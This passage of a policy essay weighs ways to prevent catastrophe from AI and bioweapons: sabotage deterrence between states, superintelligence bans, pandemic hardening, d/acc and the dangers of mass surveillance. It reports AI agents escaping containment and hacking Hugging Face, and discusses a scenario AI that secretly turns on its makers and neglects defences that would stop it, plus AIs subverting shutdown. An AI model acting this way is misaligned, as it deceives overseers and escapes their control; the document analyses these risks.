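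Byrnes has also challenged Nielsen's low opinion of alignment, arguing that if a single AI or its owner comes to dominate the world, everything depends on whether that AI is aligned. Nielsen replies that alignment remains a subsidiary goal and that companies will always pay for plenty of it. He thinks alignment work has so far brought such an outcome closer in time but probably made it less likely.

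### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states hold one another back without a treaty, by each threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that comes close to dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief.

The project they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. If one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, do the work of a million people. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state that reached this point might be able to dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger everyone else, so rivals would have a reason to disable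 the project before it finished. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply.

A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers. If it saw something alarming, it could move on to covert sabotage of a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks on the same targets, and at worst to wider hostilities. The authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that the targets would be very hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the site would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

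Deterrence under MAIM works only as long as AI projects remain easy to damage, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences to stay vulnerable to each other. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, telling rivals in advance which acts would provoke which response, and allowing inspections. An AI inspector might one day report only whether a site was creating a forbidden kind of model.

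The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it would give states time to agree on verification, after which they could develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

### What rivals can see and what sabotage can stop

A state deciding whether to attack a rival has to know what the rival is doing, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often would not. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but they may be a poor guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which it had built with much less money and infrastructure than American developers used. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Spying to get a warning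 also looks much like spying to steal a rival's methods.

A state can make a dangerous mistake by attacking or by waiting. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials mistake a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips, meant for a national cloud-computing service, for a bid for superintelligence. Attacking could start a war for no reason, but if they wait and are wrong, they may lose everything. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, which gives both a reason to strike first. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

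David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a fully automated research programme is a very late red line, because little time may remain. AI's share of research also grows gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but the threat is not convincing unless the state making it can monitor the red line, which requires inspections.

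Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a model can go back to the last uncorrupted copy. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government might see little to lose by continuing its programme. If it stops, it gives up the programme for certain. If it continues, it could still lose the programme to a rival's sabotage, but it has a chance of finishing first.

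Suppose a government places value V on finishing, sabotage has a chance s of stopping it, and successful sabotage causes it an extra loss K, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Continuing is worth (1 − s)V − sK and stopping is worth zero, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if K is greater than V(1 − s)/s. K must exceed a ninth of V if sabotage works nine times in ten, and all of V if it works half the time. A government that expects to win lasting dominance will place a very high value on finishing. If it thinks its rival would carry on regardless, stopping is worth less than zero and the threat has to be larger still. Abecassis concludes that states would probably have to threaten targets unconnected with AI, which makes escalation much more likely.

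In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would spy and consider sabotage anyway, they argue, and agreed warnings and inspections would make them less likely to blunder. They say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also say that red lines need not be precise, since American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

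They also think MAIM is useful even if a state continues its project, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to the others. They think the fear of losing a project is a deterrent whoever sabotages it, so it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. This is their reply to an objection that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

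The reply is persuasive about the dangers of an unrestrained race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that both deterrence and a race carry a real risk of escalation. The reply is less persuasive about false alarms. A public commitment to sabotage would make it harder for a government to ignore ambiguous evidence. The months-to-years estimate is also little reassurance if spies notice the recursion late.

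Two of the three RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, would rather make AI harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want to deter conflict by making the industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would weaken the temptation to strike first, but it would also make it harder to stop a project that really was about to go wrong, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave data centres exposed.

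### Treaties and the proposed American ban

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the collection of large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. But states would then be preventing advanced AI altogether, including many of its benefits, instead of intervening at the last moment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes this approach. Its two main parts are controls on AI chips and restrictions on research that contributes to more capable general AI or could undermine verification methods. Developers could still build safe and useful systems for narrow purposes. Countries would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, then move to the full agreement in stages.

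The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include a several-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. Some of the research needed to meet these conditions may require advanced systems, so the drafters would have to allow it without restarting the race.

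Hendrycks and colleagues regard a voluntary moratorium as hopeless because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret. The draft treaty addresses secret violations through verification, but its members would still need some means of coercion to stop a country that broke the agreement openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce a moratorium. The two approaches overlap, since the treaty needs a threat behind it and a stable version of MAIM needs inspections.

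In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to the press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. The announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. By early December, Congress had not passed the bill.

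The definition is very broad. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and Common Dreams adds those that can subvert shutdown commands. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything. Matching people at many tasks is a much lower threshold, and a court could reasonably ask whether products already on sale have passed it. A lower threshold gives more warning, but regulators would have to examine many more developers.

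### One-off acts, lasting bans and who has to be watched

A single act of preemption seems to need the least surveillance. The most ambitious version is the "pivotal act", in which whoever first has a powerful AI uses it to stop everybody else, for example by destroying the world's AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this idea in favour of deterrence between states. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use the term both for taking control of the world forever and for merely keeping anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future. The second aim might be much easier.

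Neither aim removes the need for surveillance. Somebody has to find the project in the first place. Destroying chips leaves the knowledge of how to make them, so somebody also has to watch for signs of rebuilding or accept a delay of only a few years. MAIM begins with spying on the communications, devices and workplaces of AI developers, and the spying would continue for as long as the standoff did, with no obvious end.

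A ban requires more regular monitoring, though of far fewer people than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. According to the draft treaty, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict. Even 100,000 people would be only one in 83,000 of the world's population. The best argument for stopping a capability early is that nearly everybody else could ignore the monitoring, though those people might find it very intrusive.

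How long the number would stay small depends partly on what the ban forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with the draft treaty's restrictions, especially within the countries that sign it, but leaves open which research they should restrict. If the forbidden work closely resembles permitted work, inspectors have to look at both. In countries that do not sign, there may be no inspectors, and other governments would have to rely on espionage.

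The case also depends on how expensive the capability remains. Nielsen expects the first ASI to be extremely expensive and cheaper ones to follow. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each one, which is a good reason for the draft treaty to restrict research as well. But that shifts the monitoring from machines to people. If someone could eventually build a dangerous system on an ordinary computer, a ban would have to cover everyone who owned one and would lose its main advantage over the Panopticon. Signatories would need to meet the conditions for lifting the halt, or find some other protection, before then.

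## The case that hardening can go far enough

Bans and sabotage are easiest to enforce while a dangerous capability is rare and expensive. Hardening would keep working after the capability became cheap, and nobody would have to find out who had it. Some writers think the hardening ceiling for disease, at least, could rise until no attacker could start a catastrophic epidemic. Their proposals would do nothing against easy nukes, but if they are right about pathogens, one of the main arguments for watching everybody will eventually stop applying.

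### A world immune to pandemics

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) that several technologies would let the world immediately contain any new pandemic, natural or deliberate, if they kept improving. These technologies would work against a pathogen that nobody had seen before, so defenders could install them in advance without guessing what an attacker might choose.

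Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample, including that of unknown organisms, and the price of sequencing had been falling exponentially. Shulman expected it to become cheap enough to monitor single buildings, for instance by testing the water that condenses in air-conditioning systems. Once a new disease was spreading, infected people would be identified through frequent testing of the whole population and would then isolate. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing found 3 per cent of residents infected. Ten days later the figure was 0.3 per cent, and then it fell to zero.

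Barriers and sterilization would stop much of the remaining transmission. Buildings could filter and sterilize their air, and people could wear protective suits where that was impossible. Robots, controlled by AI or by people at a distance, could do work that would otherwise bring people together.

Shulman thinks little of this would help an attacker. Much biological research might, and he illustrates the problem with a technology that has a 60 per cent chance of doing some good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is only a fifth of the good it might do. Unlike an air filter, a defence that depends on understanding every possible attack also produces a list of attacks, including any it cannot stop.

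If the chance of a biological catastrophe stayed at 0.05 per cent a year, the average wait for one would be 2,000 years, and a catastrophe would be almost certain over enough millennia. If detection and barriers brought the chance close to zero, the danger would last only from the invention of the weapons until the defences were in place. Shulman calls such a period a "time of perils". He thinks many countries will probably have enough sequencing capacity by 2050 and that the world will probably survive the years or decades of exposure.

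In Bostrom's terms, this would make pandemic weapons a temporary vulnerability. But Shulman's plan is only partly hardening, because mass testing and isolation are active defence and need people to cooperate. He acknowledges that compliance varied greatly between countries during COVID-19. A government that tested everybody and strictly enforced isolation would need considerable powers, though only during an outbreak.

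### Laboratory prices and fire codes

Shulman judges how much to spend on stopping a pandemic by the damage it would do. If isolation measures cost more than 10 per cent of a year's output, it is worth spending 10 per cent to stop the disease. He thinks it would be worth spending most of the world's output to stop a pathogen more than 100 times as lethal as COVID-19.

To see what that could achieve, he considers living at BSL-4, the highest of the four American laboratory containment levels, where staff wear pressurised suits and the building filters its air. Such a laboratory cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, while the median home in San Francisco sold for nearly $1,000 per square foot. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, repeats the comparison for BSL-3, the next level down, and puts both the laboratory and the home at very roughly $1,000 per square foot. He calls the comparison slightly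 tongue-in-cheek, but thinks it suggests that people could secure all their buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

The comparison makes containment look more affordable than it is. San Francisco prices include some of the world's most expensive land, and the laboratory figure appears to cover only the building. At $1,000 per square foot, 100 square feet for each American would cost about $34 trillion, roughly a year of the country's output. Doing the same for everyone on Earth would cost about $830 trillion, more than six years of world output. Growing food under similar protection would also require thousands of square feet of greenhouse per person.

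Shulman thinks mass production would cut the price of this protection severalfold, and guesses that with years of warning some rich countries could build it through a mobilization like that of the Second World War. Without a warning, he expects only a limited number of protected sites. Widespread protection would probably need a much richer world, perhaps one that AI and robotics had made orders of magnitude richer. The most complete hardening may therefore depend on AI, the technology that other writers in this debate most want to delay.

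Fire safety is a precedent for spending heavily on everyday protection. Nielsen points out that societies make the surroundings safer instead of trying to make matches safe. He says that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. His source is Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues (2017), in *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, whose total of $328.5 billion also includes $55.4 billion in losses from fires. Protection alone cost $273.1 billion, or about 1.6 per cent of GDP. According to a University at Buffalo release, *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017), the total covers only buildings, not wildfires or vehicle fires.

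The corrected figure still supports Nielsen's argument. Americans spent about five dollars on fire protection for every dollar they lost to fire, without resorting to mass surveillance. This spending was a larger share of output than the 1 per cent that Bostrom allowed for his High-tech Panopticon. But a pathogen, unlike a fire, can be carried to another continent by people who were briefly near it. Someone could also study the defences and design a pathogen to evade them.

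### What filters and lamps do for the people in the room

Clean-air technology can greatly reduce the amount of active virus in the air. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths that appear safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits. According to Columbia University's *Far-UVC Light Can Virtually Eliminate Airborne Virus in an Occupied Room*, these lamps inactivated more than 99 per cent of an airborne virus in an occupied workplace. High-efficiency (HEPA) filters have cut levels of the COVID-19 virus by up to 99 per cent. Neither figure measures how many people would have avoided infection.

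Randomized trials in care homes have found much smaller benefits, or none. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian homes. They switched the units on and off in alternating periods over 110 weeks and counted 227 respiratory infections with the light on and 248 with it off. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the light on, a difference that could easily have been chance. The researchers later added an analysis of the trend over the whole study, which found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 per cent. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a halving of infections, but not a small effect.

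A British trial involving more than 1,100 residents compared 48 care homes that had portable HEPA filters with 47 that did not. The researchers found no evidence that the filters reduced winter respiratory infections. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* quotes a Harvard scientist, Joseph Allen, who objected that nobody could tell how often the filters were running. The University of Bristol, which led the study, reported high compliance, but no researchers had visited the homes. Even if Allen is right, the result matters for policy, because filters can't protect anyone when staff switch them off.

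The most encouraging figure comes from a weaker study. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary Danish care homes with two that had far-UVC lamps. Hospital-treated infections were 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms. They were 31 per cent lower in the home that also had lamps in the bedrooms, a difference compatible with no effect. Adding bedroom lamps should not have reduced the benefit. The homes were not assigned at random, and the one with the better result had younger residents and daily cleaning of its common rooms. The paper presents its findings as preliminary and lists the lamp manufacturer among the researchers' affiliations.

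Better evidence may come from France. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial in which researchers installed 848 units in 12 nursing homes. Some units had hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so that nobody on site could tell which ones worked. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. A Canadian trial of far-UVC with 550 participants, registered as *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, finished in May 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

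These trials probably understate how well air treatment would work if it were used everywhere. The Australian units did not cover bedrooms, and residents could catch an infection in an untreated room or from a visitor who caught it in an untreated shop. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, which summarises a review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent, with large uncertainties about real buildings.

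Where the true value falls in that range matters a great deal. Suppose each infected person would normally infect R others, treated air prevents a share *a* of those infections, and other measures prevent a share *m* of the remainder. Each case then leads to R(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) new ones, and the epidemic shrinks if that number is below one. The table shows how large *m* must be for this to happen with a disease about as contagious as early COVID-19 (R = 3) and one about as contagious as measles (R = 15).

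| Infections that treated air prevents | Share of the rest to prevent if R = 3 | Share of the rest to prevent if R = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent, the Australian estimate | 63 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 52 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 75 per cent | None | 73 per cent |

At the top of the range, clean air alone would stop a disease like early COVID-19. It would not be enough against something like measles, where masks, vaccines or isolation would have to provide most of the protection.

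### Masks that already exist

Better masks are the cheapest item on the list and need no new technology. An elastomeric respirator, which is a rubber-like mask with replaceable filters, costs $20 to $40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. A disposable N95 mask costs about $1, but the reusable kind lasts for thousands of shifts and protects the wearer better.

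That extra protection could be decisive. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, reports an analysis of a pandemic as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025). The analysis found that disposable N95s would not keep indoor workers safe, and that these workers would need elastomeric respirators or something better. ALLFED worries that without such protection, workers in vital industries would stay at home and supplies of food, power and water would fail.

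At $30 each, respirators for every American would cost about $10 billion, less than 4 per cent of what the country spent on fire protection in 2014. Respirators for the whole world would cost about $250 billion. Bostrom's Panopticon, at $140 per person per year, would cost that much every eleven weeks. The estimate leaves out spare filters, storage and fitting, and masks don't protect people who take them off to eat with an infected relative. It still shows that much more hardening could be done at a price rich countries could easily pay.

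Governments have bought very little of the protective equipment that hardening would require. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommended that the US government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million. Six months later, the centre's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025) reported that the national reserve still consisted mostly of foreign-made disposable masks, whose production can take months to increase in an emergency. Some organizations have been throwing away the protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires.

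Clean air is at an earlier stage. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) puts federal spending on new indoor-air technology at $150 million, about what the United States spends on fire protection every five hours. In Canada, CHAIR (2026), a coalition that works on hospital infections, announced in October that hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia would test ultraviolet units throughout their facilities. At that point, the coalition had letters of intent but no results.

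### Defence without trusted rulers

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to extend the same approach well beyond disease. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He divides the work into four domains:

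- Physical defence, which includes resilient local infrastructure such as solar panels and batteries.
- Biological defence, including clean indoor air, early detection and vaccines with openly published designs.
- Cyber defence, such as secure hardware and software whose correctness a computer can prove.
- Information defence, meaning tools that help people judge claims, such as prediction markets and the crowd-written corrections called Community Notes.

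Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or somebody offers to protect them and takes permanent charge. He therefore rejects defences that work only if "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

He quotes Bostrom's description of the "freedom tag" as an example of the extreme central control he wants to avoid. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He argues that COVID-19 may have come from research that several governments funded, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on a laboratory leak. People would still have to trust a state that watched everybody to run its own laboratories safely, because the tags would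 not protect them from its mistakes.

Buterin also opposes a general slowdown, because whoever cheats most successfully would get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time and gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example. This puts him closer to advocates of selective bans than his slogan suggests.

In July 2025 Buterin applied these ideas to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the attacker in the scenario has astonishing technology while everyone else has only today's defences. He reasons that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He thinks a biological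 attack would still be extremely dangerous, but unlikely to wipe out humanity outright.

He advises people to "armor the sheep" more and hunt wolves less. He thinks universal surveillance is unworkable in a world without a dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defence and use it to attack. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He admits that he expects AI to develop more slowly than it does in the scenario, and that slower development would make his arguments stronger.

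### Active shields and sensors everywhere

The idea of surrounding people with automatic protection is much older than d/acc. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler considered the danger that replicators, tiny machines that copy themselves, might spread through the environment. He proposed "active shields", machines that would patrol for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. A shield able to stop every replicator would be far harder to design than a single replicator, so he also wanted researchers to work in sealed laboratories while the defences were being developed.

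Bill Joy objected in 2000 that such a shield would be extremely dangerous, because it might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. Whoever controlled it would also have machines everywhere that could destroy things. Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson address that second problem in *Gaming the Future* (2022) by proposing "multipolar" shields, which many parties would run and check so that no single authority was in control.

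More recent proposals would give individuals their own protective devices. Nielsen describes an idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, head of Red Queen Bio, for a wearable device that would detect airborne threats and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people carry pocket air testers. A day after scientists sequence a new virus, a software update enables the testers to detect it. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to end the outbreak because air filters have already reduced transmission.

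Filters and masks are hardening, since they work even if nobody has noticed an attack. A tester that triggers a response is active defence, and it can fail by missing the threat. Neither is surveillance in the sense that matters for the Panopticon, provided the device tests only the air and reports only to its owner. But the same tester can identify an infected person from a single breath, and sending that result to an employer or the police would be surveillance of people. A sensor that could recognise a pathogen in a private workshop would be surveillance of preparations for an attack.

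Putting sensors everywhere may make hardening more effective, but it is not itself hardening. To protect privacy, Buterin would have testers share data using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and differential privacy, which adds enough statistical noise to hide any individual. Nielsen agrees that protection should come from the design and not from trusted authorities. He points out that fire, aviation and nuclear safety all depend on some kind of surveillance, but that surveillance gives those who watch power over those they watch. He does not think anyone yet knows how to build a system that reliably prevents this.

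### Slow institutions and missing buyers

Nielsen's worry that discoveries will outpace institutions applies even where a good defence exists, because the defence still has to reach nearly everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), doubts that people will build defences beforehand. He observes that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defences.

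The US mask stockpile supports Shulman's argument. It still relied on disposable masks even though elastomeric respirators are cheap and a pandemic had just shown the need for them. Shulman expects spending to rise as people come to see the danger, which would limit the risk automatically. This works if smaller disasters come before the catastrophe, but it would not help if the catastrophe came without them.

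Markets are unlikely to fill the gap. Nielsen notes that they supply safety well when failure harms customers quickly and visibly. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm falls on third parties, as it does with infection. A restaurant owner pays for germicidal lamps, but much of the benefit goes to people whom the customers would have infected later. Manufacturers face a similar problem. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the group Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no commercial firm can afford the evidence that cautious institutions demand before endorsing far-UVC.

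Buterin takes this objection seriously because refusing central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money from a technology. One of his remedies is "deep funding", in which jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to some result. Competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other projects, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors determines how the money is divided. He also suggests making the owners of computers and biological equipment liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a strong reason to secure them.

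Deep funding might pay for designs and trials, but fitting out millions of buildings is a much larger job. The fire precedent suggests it would take compulsory building codes, which Nielsen admits are expensive and unpopular, so hardening on that scale would need coercion too. But a code requires owners to install specific equipment, which an inspector can check in an afternoon, while a freedom tag monitors its wearer all day. Clean air might also offset part of its cost by preventing colds and influenza, if the trials confirm that it does.

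### If AI arrives first

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that building all these defences might take half a century, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If so, accelerating good technology would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

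Kokotajlo agrees that hardening potential targets is better when it is possible, but says that sometimes it isn't, as with murder. Societies hunt murderers because nobody could give everyone body armour. This example supports surveillance less than it seems to, because police catch most murderers after the crime. A society can survive the murders police fail to prevent, but it could not survive many failures to stop a weapon that kills millions.

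Kokotajlo also questions who would build the defences. In *AI 2027*, a single company's AI is well ahead of the rest and has secretly turned against its makers. If everyone relied on that AI for new defensive technology, it could fund an impressive list of projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop it. He also doesn't expect a friendly AI six months behind to catch up. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours that if AI improves faster than exponentially, a small lead grows, and that after one sudden leap the leader might take over.

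Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks the sabotage would be risky for the AI. Its makers could ask human experts for their own list of the best defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. He also argues that covering the world in physical infrastructure would take years, so a six-month lag might not matter. Kokotajlo replies that a company's leaders would probably trust the AI and see nothing strange in its priorities. The disagreement is mainly about how concentrated AI development will be. Buterin's defences have a reasonable chance if there are several trustworthy systems of similar ability, but it is hard to see who would install them if the only system is hostile.

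Buterin concedes in response that other measures may be needed. He would begin with legal liability for the users, operators and developers of AI. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would support an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might contain a component that let them run only if they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Ordinary laptops would be unaffected.

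This is preemption, although it targets machines instead of people and does nothing until someone uses it. It also fits poorly with the rest of d/acc, because if all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its own. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. It is meant to gain time for the defences, and he thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The defences would need that faster pace, because the Australian trial of ultraviolet units in four care homes lasted longer than the longest pause he proposes.

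## The case that total surveillance is the greater danger

If hardening fails or comes too late, Bostrom's remedy may be the only general one left, but it still wouldn't be safe. A system that can stop every plotter could also be used to stop every reformer. Some critics expect officials to abuse such a system, while others worry more about the regime that inherits it. People who are always watched may also stop pointing out their rulers' mistakes. The worst case is a world government that turns tyrannical, because it would have no rivals that could outlast it.

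### Officials and their successors

If the High-tech Panopticon employed one person for every thousand it watched, it would have about 8.3 million staff. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom finds plausible, about eight of the staff would belong to it, even if nobody had joined to do harm. Some would know which activities the software looks for, and therefore which methods are dangerous. Vetting would exclude many of these people, but a plotter who could no longer work undetected outside the system would have a strong reason to get inside it.

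Officials with ordinary motives would be tempted to widen the use of total surveillance. Once the cameras are running, looking for one more offence takes little extra work. A government that had promised to look only for mass killing could start looking for robbery, a change most voters would welcome, and later for unlicensed protest.

Replacing human watchers with software would leave fewer corrupt officers, but also fewer people who might refuse an order. Past rulers needed thousands of people to eavesdrop, make arrests and stand guard, and anyone planning to seize power had to recruit officers who might inform on them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how AI reduces the labour surveillance requires. If AI also took over much of the work of soldiers and police, a small group inside a government could attempt a coup with far fewer accomplices.

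A well-run surveillance system could also pass to a worse government. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan contrasts two routes to total control. Lenin began remaking society as soon as he took power, but the Nazi state tried to control almost every area of life only in the last years of the Second World War. A gradual change gives opponents no obvious moment to shut the system down, and by the time they agree to act, the government can use it to identify them. The system's designers could not choose who later controlled it, even if, as Bostrom hopes, a system designed in calm times would be gentler than one built in a panic.

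### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, fought over who should set the limits on such uses. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that the department already used the company's model, Claude, extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. According to the copy posted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but wanted the contracts to exclude two uses, one of which was mass domestic surveillance. Common Dreams quotes his reason, that it is "incompatible with democratic values". The other was weapons that kill without human involvement, according to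 Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), which reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. Amodei confirmed this on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and announced that the company would go to court. He said the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic*, an article for The Next Web, that emails the court released show the two sides had fought over the limits on the model, not access to it.

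In late August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. Whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens is a separate question.

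None of this proves that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, since elected officials answer to voters and a company's chief executive does not. Amodei himself accepted that it, not private companies, makes military decisions. But if every lawful use is allowed, the only limit is the law, which a later legislature can change. A supplier's refusal is a weak limit too, because a government can turn to another supplier. The court's ruling came almost six months after the Pentagon's letter, and a government could do a great deal in that time in an emergency like the ones Bostrom imagines.

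### Keeping quiet about mistakes

Totalitarian rulers have often overlooked disasters that threatened them. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames the concentration of power, made worse by fear. Anyone who warns of a looming disaster comes close to criticising the leader, so people keep bad news to themselves. Caplan therefore counts the other catastrophes that a totalitarian state fails to prevent among the harms of totalitarianism.

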